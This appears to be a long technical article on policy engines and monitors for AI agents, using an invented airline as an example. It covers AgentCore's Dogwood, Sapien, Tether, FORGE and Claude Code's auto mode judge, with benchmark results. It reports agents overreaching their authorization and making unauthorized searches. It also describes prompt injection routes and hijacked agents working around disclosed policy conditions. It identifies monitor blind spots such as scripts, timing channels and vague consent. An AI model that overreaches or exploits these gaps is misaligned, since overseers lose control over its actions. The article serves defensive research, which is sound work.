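AWS has extended the service several times since March. In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that policies could use the company's guardrails, which check for prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. A policy's verdict can now depend on a guardrail's score. The same score still produces the same verdict, but the score is an estimate and can be wrong.

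In August AWS added support for rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions, written in Dogwood, a language that also accepts every Cedar policy. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) notes that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on these new conditions. In December AWS released a preview of its newest addition, Greenlight. It drafts rules from company documents, flags conflicts between them and deploys the approved ones to the AgentCore gateway, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to check that its agents follow airline policy, though this does not yet show whether it works.

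Academic designs can do more than allow or deny an action. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, some conditions and a response, such as asking the user or making the agent re-examine what it has done. The same format works for agents that run code, control robots or drive cars. *Progent* (2025) wraps an agent's tools to check every call against allow and forbid rules, and it can specify a fallback for blocked calls. An outside assessment, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), notes that Progent does not address attacks on the text an agent writes, and that its guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies. Progent includes tools that check policies for type errors and overlapping conditions, but these tools cannot add missing rules.

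### A test on fifty airline tasks

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measures the effect of rules like the cancellation rule on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and the scoring software inspects the database afterwards. The agent receives the airline's policy as text, but the tools do not enforce it. A cancellation tool may check that the reservation exists and then cancel it, even if the policy forbids that.

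The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error. An airline would have trouble noticing such failures, because the log contains nothing unusual and the agent can tell the customer that all is well.

The researchers then added four checks, which they call gates. Each gate is a short piece of ordinary code that reads the proposed call and the database, then either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. It changes nothing and uses no language model. One gate blocks ineligible cancellations, one blocks baggage changes that break the allowance rules, and one blocks changes to the number of passengers. The fourth blocks changes to records that the agent has not yet read, so it depends on earlier actions and isn't strictly a rule about a single action. The gates fail open, which is reasonable in an experiment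 but risky for refunds.

The researchers ran each of the 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without. Success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without the gates to 105 (42.0%) with them, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). They repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task and got a gain of 12.3 points, so the original result was not due to a lucky set of runs. The repetition used the same 50 tasks, though, so it does not show that the gates would help as much on others.

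If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly in tasks where they blocked something. They did so in 26 tasks, where success rose by 19.2 points. In the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points. Weighting each figure by its number of tasks recovers the total:

(26 × 19.2 + 24 × 5.0) ÷ 50 = 12.4

The tasks where a gate fired contribute 10.0 of those points, and the other tasks contribute 2.4. The 2.4 points may be chance, since the interval for those 24 tasks runs from −5.0 to 14.2. So about ten points is a more cautious estimate of the gates' effect.

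The gates also made the agent more consistent. It succeeded on all five attempts in 13 of the 50 tasks with the gates, compared with only 4 without them. This consistency matters more to an airline than the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, because an airline serves each passenger once.

In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several configurations, agents with the gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16. However, a gate cannot make the agent find the right solution. In another task, the gate kept rejecting the agent's call, the agent found no permitted alternative, and all five runs failed. Even with the gates, 58% of all runs failed.

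With gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is tentative because nobody has replicated it and the confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates fired in 43 of the 250 runs, so the stronger model still proposed changes that the policy, as encoded in the gates, forbids. Success fell in three of the tasks where they fired. The researchers had chosen the gates while working with the weaker model, and rules that suit one model may block too much for another.

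The researchers did not test whether more forceful instructions to the model would have achieved the same gain. Instructions would not help much when a customer lies about the facts, but they might prevent other mistakes. Part of the gain may come from the explanation that accompanies a rejection, not from the block alone. The researchers also tested the gates on the same policy and tasks they wrote them for. On a subset of eight tasks where the targeted errors were common, the gain was 30 points, more than twice the gain on the full set, so a vendor could advertise a much larger benefit by choosing the tasks.

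### Auditing each rule

The overall gain conceals large differences between the gates. Reddy and colleagues compared every block with the benchmark's reference solution. A block counted as right if the solution also avoided the action, and as wrong if the solution included it. A rule's precision is the share of its blocks that were right. The audit pooled several runs and included a fifth gate that the researchers had left out of the main test:

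| Gate | Blocks | Right | Precision | Change in success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Change to an unread record | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy (not in main test) | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, so it mostly stopped agents from doing their jobs. Both gates are deterministic, meaning they give the same answer to the same input, but that didn't prevent the baggage gate from being consistently wrong. If the invented airline looked only at total success, it could deploy both without noticing the baggage gate's errors.

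Removing the passenger gate seemed to improve task success, although all nine of its blocks were correct. This may be noise, since these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the main result, or the agent may often have failed the task anyway after a correct block. Precision and the effect on success are separate measurements, and neither shows how many violations a rule missed, which recall measures.

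After 161 correct blocks, a rule's true error rate could still be almost 2%, even if the blocks were independent. These blocks were not independent, because the agent attempted the same tasks many times, so the uncertainty is larger. The airline should audit each rule on its own traffic, starting with the blocks that it can check against a human decision. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode, in which AgentCore records what a rule would have decided without enforcing it. The airline could have staff review a sample of those decisions before it enforces the rule, since a wrong block could strand a passenger.

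### Where the gain disappeared

Reddy and colleagues also tried gates on eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of their own conditions. Success went from 40 of 64 runs to 37, a difference that could easily be chance. If an agent tries to cancel an order that has already shipped, for example, the tool returns an error and changes nothing, so the agent can try something else. A gate that repeats this check adds no protection, and it does harm if it is faulty. Most of the small drop came from a bug in one gate, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

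On a second benchmark, which tests whether models call functions correctly, a gate that checked whether the requested function existed never fired in 200 entries. The agents still made mistakes, mostly by calling functions in the wrong order.

An airline that controls its cancellation tool should therefore consider putting the rule in the tool itself. The check then applies to every agent and employee, however they reach the tool. A separate policy engine makes more sense when an outside company owns the tool, when agents need stricter limits than staff, or when auditors want all the rules in one place.

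### What a rule about one action cannot decide

A rule can use only facts that the engine can look up. If the manual lets passengers cancel "on compassionate grounds", no database field shows whether a case qualifies. A supervisor has to decide that, and the engine can then check whether the supervisor has recorded an approval.

Rules also cover only the cases that their writers foresaw. The cancellation rule above doesn't cover flights that the airline itself cancels, so it would wrongly refuse a passenger with a week-old basic ticket for such a flight. It can also allow the wrong action. If the passenger who writes "cancel my trip" has two flexible bookings, the rule permits either cancellation because it has no information about which trip she meant.

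Finally, a series of permitted calls can add up to something the company would never permit, as with the airline's repeated refunds under the $500 cap. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives a similar example, in which an agent places repeated orders that each fall below the approval threshold. A stateless rule allows them all because it evaluates each order without considering the earlier ones.

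## Writing rules that depend on the task and on earlier actions

An assistant with access to a bank account proposes to send $60 to Dana. The payment is correct if the user wrote "refund the person who sent me money last week" and Dana is that person, but unauthorized if the user only asked for a summary of the inbox. The tool call is identical in both cases, so a rule based only on the call has to allow both or deny both.

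In a second case, a coding agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, as its user wants. It then copies a confidential inventory of the company's servers into the report and runs the same upload command again, this time leaking the inventory.

These cases need stateful rules, whose verdict depends on what the agent has already done or read. The payment also needs a rule that fits the user's request. An engine has to keep a record to apply stateful rules, and existing designs differ mainly in what they record, from a plain log of tool calls to the origin of each file.

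### Rules over a log of calls

Rules in Dogwood, the AWS language that extends Cedar, can depend on a log of tool calls. The engine adds one event when an agent requests a call and another when the call completes. A rule can check whether a matching event occurred within a set period, count such events, or add up their amounts. In one AWS example, an agent can sell shares only if someone approved the sale of the same number of the same stock within the past hour. Another example permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up in the past hour. This rule doesn't stop an agent from paying the wrong account if it looked up that account's balance first.

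The invented airline could use Dogwood to stop repeated refunds, by capping the total for each booking at $500 a day. It would have to choose carefully which events to add up. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of an agent that makes three $2,000 transfers at the same moment under a $5,000 limit. A rule that adds up completed transfers finds none at each check and lets all $6,000 go. A rule that adds up requests reaches $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and denies the third. The two rules differ by one word. (The safer one presumably also counts transfers that later fail, so it may refuse some that it should allow.)

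Dogwood's log covers a single session and starts empty. The calling program chooses the session's identifier. If the airline opened a session for every conversation, a passenger who wrote again an hour later could collect another $500. Conditions also can't look back more than 24 hours. The airline's payment system has neither limitation, since it stores every refund on the booking. A rule that reads the refund total from the payment system is stateless and simpler, although simultaneous refunds would still need care. Dogwood is more useful for facts that no database holds, such as whether the agent has opened a passenger's medical form during this conversation.

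The log also needs protection. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's developers warn that its rules are meaningful only with trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and that one customer's history must never be exposed to another. They offer the open-source interpreter only for experiments. AgentCore runs Dogwood in production, but it ends open sessions when an operator adds or changes a stateful rule, because the old log no longer matches the new rules. At the airline, a midday rule change would interrupt every conversation in progress.

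### A policy for each task

Dogwood's rules stay the same whatever the user asks, which is reasonable for the airline's agents because they do only a handful of jobs. A general assistant may pay a bill and summarize an inbox in the same morning, and a fixed rule about payments would either allow theft while the agent summarizes the inbox or block legitimate refunds. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a new policy for every request. The policy engine, also called Sapien, came from Google in October 2026.

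Before the agent starts work, a generator model receives the user's request and the documentation for the available tools. It receives no emails, web pages or tool results, so a prompt injection hidden in them cannot reach it. The model drafts a policy, then checks the draft against a list of common mistakes and produces a final version.

The policy describes which sequences of tool calls may occur. It uses the notation of regular expressions, which can state that one step follows another, that either of two steps will do, or that a step may repeat. Sapien adds a way to let two sub-tasks interleave. A step can also save its result under a name, and a later step can carry a condition on that result, which the generator writes as a short Python function. For the refund request, the policy might amount to this:

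```
first:  list_transactions, saved as "history"

then:   send_money(recipient, amount)
        only if "history" contains a transaction
            from that recipient
            for that amount
            dated last week
```

Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. This one has three states: nothing read, history read, and refund paid. Before each call runs, the engine looks for a permitted move out of the current state that matches the call. Suppose the history shows that Dana sent $60 last Tuesday and that nobody else sent money that week:

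| Proposed call | State before the call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Send $60 to Dana | Nothing read | Deny: the agent has not read the history |
| List the transactions | Nothing read | Allow, and save the history |
| Send $60 to an account named in an email | History read | Deny: that account sent nothing last week |
| Send $600 to Dana | History read | Deny: she sent $60 |
| Send $60 to Dana | History read | Allow |
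| Send $60 to Dana again | Refund paid | Deny: no move remains |

If the user instead asks for a summary of the inbox, the generator should write a policy with no payment step, so no state of the automaton has a transition that matches a payment.

The condition on the payment has to compare the recipient and the amount with the same transaction. If it checked them separately, the agent could pay one sender the amount that another had sent. If two people sent money last week, the policy allows a refund to either, because the request does not specify which one. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect such ambiguity and ask the user before it writes the policy.

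When a call could be a step in either of two sub-tasks, Sapien keeps both interpretations until a later call rules one out. An agent that needs to search an inbox for an invoice and for a colleague's question can therefore run the two searches in either order.

The steps a request requires aren't always known in advance. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list at a certain web address, the first policy permits only fetching that page and leaves the later steps unspecified. Once the agent has the page, the generator uses its contents to write a second policy for the remaining steps. This lets outside text into policy generation after all. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user chose to delegate to the page, so tampering with it is like tampering with the request. Their reply is fair for a private list but much weaker for a page that strangers can edit.

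Code cannot test every condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. For this check, a policy can use a model judge that receives only the document and the email. The judge can block a call that the other rules allow, but it cannot allow a call that they block, so an attacker who deceives it still cannot redirect the email to a recipient those rules forbid.

The agent has the full policy in its context from the start, and each denial includes the code of the condition that failed. This helps an honest agent plan its work, but it also gives a hijacked agent the exact conditions to work around, so a fair test has to assume the attacker knows them.

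### How much a hijacked agent could still do

Tests of prompt injection usually plant hostile text and count how often the agent obeys it. A low count may mean only that the model is good at ignoring such text. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already controls the agent completely and asked whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal.

The researchers used two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings, and pairing each task with every attacker goal in its setting gives 949 attacks. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks involving 32 applications. It has no attacker goals, so the researchers wrote 212, aimed at tools and data that the tasks themselves need.

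An attack counted as blocked if the policy completely forbade a tool the attack needed. On AgentDojo, it counted as successful if the policy allowed the benchmark's own attack sequence. In other cases, a second model used the policy and the attacker's goal to search for a permitted sequence that would achieve that goal, and people judged the rest. The researchers also assumed that every model judge had been fooled, and that any gap filled from text the attacker could alter permitted everything.

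The baseline was a list of permitted tools that a model writes for each task:

| Test | Attacks blocked by the tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks on each of four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks on each of four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all 212 attacks on one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

On AgentDojo, many attacks need a tool that the task does not use, so even the simple list stops more than four in five. Toolathlon is harder because its attacks misuse tools that the agent must have. Its top figure of 85% is 34 of 40 attacks, a sample so small that chance alone could move the figure by ten points. The result for Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 212 attacks is more reliable, and it shows that about one attack in three is still possible.

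More than 80% of the remaining attacks on each benchmark depend on the meaning of some content. In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a summary, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. The policy can restrict which file the agent writes, but code cannot check whether the summary is true. One attack goal in AgentDojo is to make the agent output a certain sentence, which involves no tool call. This goal accounts for 36% of the attacks that succeeded on that benchmark.

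In 16% of the successful Toolathlon attacks, the generator had written a looser policy than it could have. It often specified the folder but not the filename, which left the other files in that folder open to changes.

Agents under Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as agents with no policy. They finished 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks that all four models attempted, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Some failures occurred because the generated policy relied on wrong assumptions about data the generator had not seen. One policy used the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury".

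Agents on Toolathlon got past 84% of denials within one retry. On AgentDojo, denials usually blocked the one action the task required, and agents made a call that the policy allowed after only 17 of 54 denials.

Sapien's larger drawback is that it slows the agent down. On AgentDojo, writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per task, and the average total time per task was 66 to 144 seconds, up from 12 to 62 seconds without a policy. A passenger waiting for a refund would notice the difference. Toolathlon's longer tasks took 24% more time on average, rising from 548 seconds to 679. The airline could avoid most of the delay by reusing a policy template for each common request, which Tiffany and colleagues also propose.

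### Labels that follow the data

Sapien works best with narrow tools. A call to send money includes the recipient and the amount, but a call to run a Python program doesn't show what the program will do. Tiffany and colleagues disabled Toolathlon's general Python tool for every agent they tested. The leaked inventory is the same kind of problem, because the upload command includes the report's name but not where its contents came from.

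Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data as sensitive or untrusted and carrying the label along wherever the data goes. Denning published the mathematics in 1976. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, apply the idea to agents that run shell commands. Their example policy places every file on two scales:

*Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret*

*Trusted < Untrusted*

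When a program combines several files, the result takes the highest label on each scale. Merging an inventory that is Sensitive and Trusted with a web page that is Public and Untrusted produces a file that is Sensitive and Untrusted. The agent's working memory also has a label, which rises to match whatever the agent reads. Any file the agent then writes gets at least that label, since it may repeat what the agent read. A rule can then simply allow only Public files to leave the machine.

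The engine still has to find out what a command does. Tether, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, runs the command first and decides afterwards:

1. The command runs in a disposable sandbox. It can read the real files, but its changes go into a temporary layer, and a local proxy holds its network requests.
2. Tether records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel to open a file, write data or make a connection. It translates them into simple actions such as "copy" or "upload".
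3. When the command tries to reach the network, and again when it finishes, a monitor compares those actions with the rules and the current labels.
4. If the rules allow everything so far, Tether releases the network request or saves the file changes to the real system. Otherwise it discards them.

Here are the three commands from the start of the section, with a rule that only Public files may go to the website. The inventory is Sensitive, and the report starts as Public:

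| Command | Inferred action | Verdict | Label on the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload from report to website | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory into the report | Copy from inventory to report | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Upload from report to website | Deny | Sensitive |

The second command is harmless by itself because the user wants to let the agent use the inventory locally. If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file, that file becomes Sensitive, and so does the report made from it. The agent can still upload an unrelated public file, which a log-based rule that banned all uploads after the copy would block. Sistla and colleagues add that log-based rules can follow data only through a fixed number of copies.

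Tether could also handle the script on the invented airline's reporting server, which deletes the booking archive and uploads a copy. A trial run would reveal both effects. If the airline had labelled the archive Sensitive and protected it against deletion, the real archive would survive and the copy would stay on the machine. However, during the trial run the proxy releases a request once everything the command has done so far complies, and Tether cannot recall the request if a later part of the command breaks a rule.

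Tether's rule language is written inside Lean, the proof checker that Cedar's developers also use. Tether's designers proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they tested. One is that if a run begins with no Secret data in the agent's memory, none ever enters it. These proofs cover sequences of actions of any length, whereas Cedar's solver can establish facts about single requests. The proofs assume that Tether infers the right actions from the system calls, which the designers could test but not prove.

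System calls show that a program read one file and then wrote another, but not whether the second file contains anything from the first. Tether therefore treats the second file as if it contains data from the first, which avoids missed leaks but causes some false alarms.

### Tether and auto mode on recorded attacks

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded trajectories from MonitoringBenchHonest, a benchmark of 88 system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena, a benchmark of more than 340 software-engineering tasks in realistic production systems. The agent does only its assigned task in some trajectories and also pursues a harmful side task in others. They replayed the same trajectories through an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode, which relies on a model judge. They ran auto mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

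Each cell below gives recall, which is the share of harmful trajectories stopped, followed by the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless ones stopped:

| Check | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% / 2.3% | 100% / 5.0% | 100% / 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 86.9% / 35.3% | 97.9% / 5.7% | 91.6% / 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 82.4% / 14.7% | 98.6% / 1.7% | 89.2% / 3.5% |

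Tether stopped all 344 harmful trajectories within its scope, but also 74 of 1,590 harmless ones. Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line does not reveal them. When given the written policy, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks, partly because it was inconsistent about websites the policy did not permit. It could also give different verdicts on the same trajectory.

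Most of Tether's advantage comes from MonitoringBenchHonest, whose 199 attacks involve only four kinds of side task. On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed 2 of 145 attacks and stopped 23 harmless trajectories, compared with 69 for Tether. Some operators would accept the missed attacks in exchange for stopping fewer harmless trajectories.

In 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent changed a protected file that wasn't mentioned in its task, sometimes while installing software. In 7, it contacted a website that wasn't declared in the task. Sistla and colleagues consider these denials correct, though they suggest that Tether could ask the user instead. The other 17 came from commands that opened secret files the agent didn't need, such as a search of every file for a word. Tether treated the agent as having read those files and blocked what it did next.

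The 100% recall applies to a selected set of attacks. Sistla and colleagues excluded trajectories that they could not replay or that used outside services they could not imitate. They then kept only trajectories in which every action ran in the foreground and had effects that Tether can model. This selection also favors Tether in the comparison with auto mode, which has no such restriction and might have caught some of the excluded attacks.

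The researchers also refined Tether's policy on benchmark traces, so its false-positive rate would probably be higher on unfamiliar work. They set each task's labels and permitted websites from its description, without using the side tasks, but an operator would have to do the same for every new kind of task. The recorded agents were not trying to evade Tether specifically. A separate red-team exercise in a small mock environment tested agents that tried to.

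By the researchers' count, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest trajectories and 22.1% of LinuxArena's require someone or something to judge content. They do not make clear whether these are shares of all trajectories or only of those outside the main test. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, whose inner workings Tether does not model. Tether can block these channels entirely, but an airline whose agents rely on a database to look up bookings could not use that option.

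### Rules about what influenced an action

Tether follows data on one machine. When several agents work together, hostile or confidential text can also travel in the messages between them. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which records messages, tool calls and results from all the agents in a graph. An arrow runs from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. The rules use Datalog, a database language that allows a definition to refer to itself:

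*An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.*

This definition covers influence through any number of steps and agents. A second definition of the same form marks events that carry sensitive data. A rule can then deny any message that has both marks and is addressed to an outsider.

FORGE can also check that an agent obtained an approval in its own session, so one agent cannot rely on another's. In a system that looks for links between drugs and health problems, each agent was supposed to get approval before searching a US government database of drug labels. When the agents had only written instructions, they made 40 unauthorized searches in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

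Palumbo and colleagues also ran FORGE on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used for their gates. Some of its rules depend on the conversation. One denies a booking that includes checked bags unless the customer asked for them. Average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model, where success rose by 31.1 points. Those cases account for the whole gain:

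33 × 31.1 ÷ 150 = 6.8 points

The gain varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 improved by 14.5 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly worse.

FORGE also made it possible to compare two kinds of rule on AgentDojo. The first was a strict form of information-flow control, which forbids consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted content. The second was a provenance policy, which asks whether the user requested the action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and in every configuration it received a reminder of the user's request after reading tool results:

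| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| List of permitted tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| Strict information-flow control | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strict rule would be unworkable at the invented airline, where agents read email from strangers all day and could hardly issue a refund afterwards. The provenance policy is nearly as secure and allows almost twice as many tasks. Compared with a simple tool list, however, it lowers the attack success rate by about two percentage points and task completion by eleven. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for refunds but not for questions about flight times. These attack success rates come from live attacks on one fairly old model, so they are not comparable with Sapien's figures, which are based on the assumption that the attacker has already taken over the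 agent.

Sapien and FORGE differ on when to write the policy. FORGE requires people to settle the policy before the agent runs. Palumbo and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that a policy generated for each task matches what the user intended. Tiffany and colleagues answer that fixed rules suit agents with a single purpose but cannot fit an assistant whose proper actions change with every request. The airline's agent has a single purpose, so staff can review one refund policy carefully and use it for millions of calls. Nobody can review every policy for a general assistant in advance, so its user has to rely on the policy generator.

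CaMeL, an earlier design by Debenedetti and colleagues, makes a plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, which reduces what an engine has to track. Palumbo and colleagues describe it as separating control flow from data flow. For example, a passenger's letter could supply the booking number for a planned refund, but text in the letter could not add a second refund to the plan. The booking number might still be false. CaMeL also has rules about where data may go, and Tiffany and colleagues think these rules could complement Sapien. They describe CaMeL's plans as fixed and limited to tasks that a user states in a single turn, although their own system competes with CaMeL. Such a plan would be hard to make for a to-do list whose items the agent sees only after opening it.

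### What a runtime monitor cannot enforce

These engines can stop an agent from acting, but they can't make it act. If hostile text persuades the airline's agent to ignore a passenger's complaint, the agent makes no forbidden call, so the engine has nothing to deny. A company has to detect neglected work another way, such as by counting unanswered complaints.

A monitor also follows one run at a time, so it can miss leaks that show up only when someone compares several runs and finds that the agent's behavior depends on a secret. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a hijacked agent could reveal information through the timing or order of calls that the policy permits. Sapien restricts which calls the agent makes, but not when it makes them or which permitted route it takes.

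The guarantees hold only for channels the engine covers. FORGE cannot control network traffic that bypasses the software libraries it monitors. Tether currently decrypts secure web traffic only for websites that the researchers imitated, so a company would need to add its own way of inspecting the rest. Tether also blocks some fast methods of moving data because they bypass the system calls it records.

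The hardest attacks to stop are those that use only permitted actions and do harm through the content. A coding agent may have to edit a file to do its job, and a malicious change to that file involves the same system calls as a useful one. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a model that reads such content and classifies what the agent is doing. The monitor's guarantees would then depend on that model being right.

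## Using a second model to judge actions

A passenger asks the invented airline to email her itinerary to her employer. The agent attaches the itinerary and adds in the message that her wheelchair request is confirmed. She named the recipient and the agent may send email, so a rule about tools and recipients allows the call. An information-flow rule could block the email, but it would also block one with only the itinerary, because the itinerary and the wheelchair request come from the same booking record. The agent should mention the request only if she wanted her employer to know about it, and the airline cannot look that up.

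A model judge can compare the email with her request and assess whether "cancel my trip" covers the booking that the agent is about to cancel. But a judge is less dependable than a policy engine, because it may give different verdicts on the same input, clever wording can sway it, and no solver can prove what it will allow. It makes sense to use a judge only where rules cannot decide, and both of the large coding products that rely on one handle most actions without it.

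### What Claude Code's auto mode reviews

In auto mode, Claude Code first lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, and any specific command the user has already allowed. It suspends broader permissions, such as running any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the judge. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, since the user can review those edits later through version control. Everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

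A downloaded project cannot switch this protection off. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a project's settings file specifies no permission checks, the session starts with manual approval instead.

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations and all tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the judge to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes the results because they can contain prompt injections. If a file contains instructions to send passwords to a website, the judge never receives them, but it can still detect that the user did not ask for the upload.

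Under this restriction, if an agent cancels a job by its number, the judge has no way to check whether the agent found that number in a query or made it up. Anthropic found that the judge did worse on overreaching actions when it was also given the explanations and results. When it was given only tool calls, it missed the fewest overreaching actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

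A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if any look like prompt injections. An attacker therefore has to get hostile text past the detector and use it to steer the agent into a call that the judge, which never receives that text, also approves.

The judge's instructions are fixed except for three parts that an operator can edit: what to trust, what to block and what to exempt. By default, it trusts only the code repository in use and has more than twenty block rules. It is instructed to assess what a command would really do, including any script the agent wrote earlier, and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. Anthropic has since added hard denials for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service. The judge is never supposed to approve these actions, so users who want to take one have to do it themselves or leave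 auto mode.

An agent can also hand work to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user's message. Every task would then look authorized. The judge therefore checks the instruction at the handoff and reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back, in case something hostile influenced them.

When the judge blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and prompts the user. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code shuts down instead.

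### The second stage and its price

The judge works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage receives the same material and reasons in writing before it decides. Anthropic published error rates for both in March 2026:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
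| 52 real overreaching actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The second stage examines only what the first flagged, so adding it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. It released about 810 of the 850 harmless calls that the first stage had flagged (95%), 39 of the 982 flagged leaks (4%), and about 11% of the flagged overreaching actions. The second stage therefore distinguishes harmless calls from leaks very well, and from overreaching actions less well.

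Without the second stage, auto mode would wrongly block about one call in twelve, and many users would probably turn it off. A second stage that reviewed only the actions the first had allowed would reduce misses but add false alarms. It would also cost much more to run, because the first stage allows nearly everything.

The 17% is the most informative figure in the table because it comes from real overreach, but it is based on only about nine missed actions, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions where an employee refused one or someone flagged one afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage, so that stage's 6.6% is probably better than it would be on new cases.

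In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the action as dangerous but then accepted weak evidence that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

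*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether models can tell when an operation is authorized, by presenting the same operation in contexts that authorize it and contexts that do not. Out of 24 pairs of cases, one model judged both cases correctly in only 4, while two others did so in 20 and 23. An operator who switches to a cheaper judge could lose most of this ability without noticing, unless the test set includes such pairs. Another judge gave an unusable answer to 67 of 160 inputs under the test's tight output limit, so the harness also needs a rule for verdicts it cannot read, which for refunds should be to deny the request.

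Auto mode gives a great deal of weight to the user's words. *Ajar* (2026) found that it allowed every call tested when the user's message contained the instruction for that call. This is reasonable when the user is a programmer who owns the code. At the invented airline, however, the user is a passenger, and her asking for a $4,000 refund does not authorize it. The airline would have to tell its judge to treat her request as a statement of what she wants and to use only the airline's policy to decide what she may have.

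### Later tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The agent took 253 actions. A model labelled each action, with people verifying labels, and 142 of the actions went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions.

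Ji and colleagues' 81% miss rate is higher than Anthropic's 17% partly because they count harmful edits to project files as misses, although those edits skip the judge. They also made their requests deliberately vague, and Anthropic found the judge weakest when it was unclear whether the user had consented. Neither figure measures the miss rate in everyday work, but the 81% is a reason for caution when users write short, vague requests, as passengers usually do.

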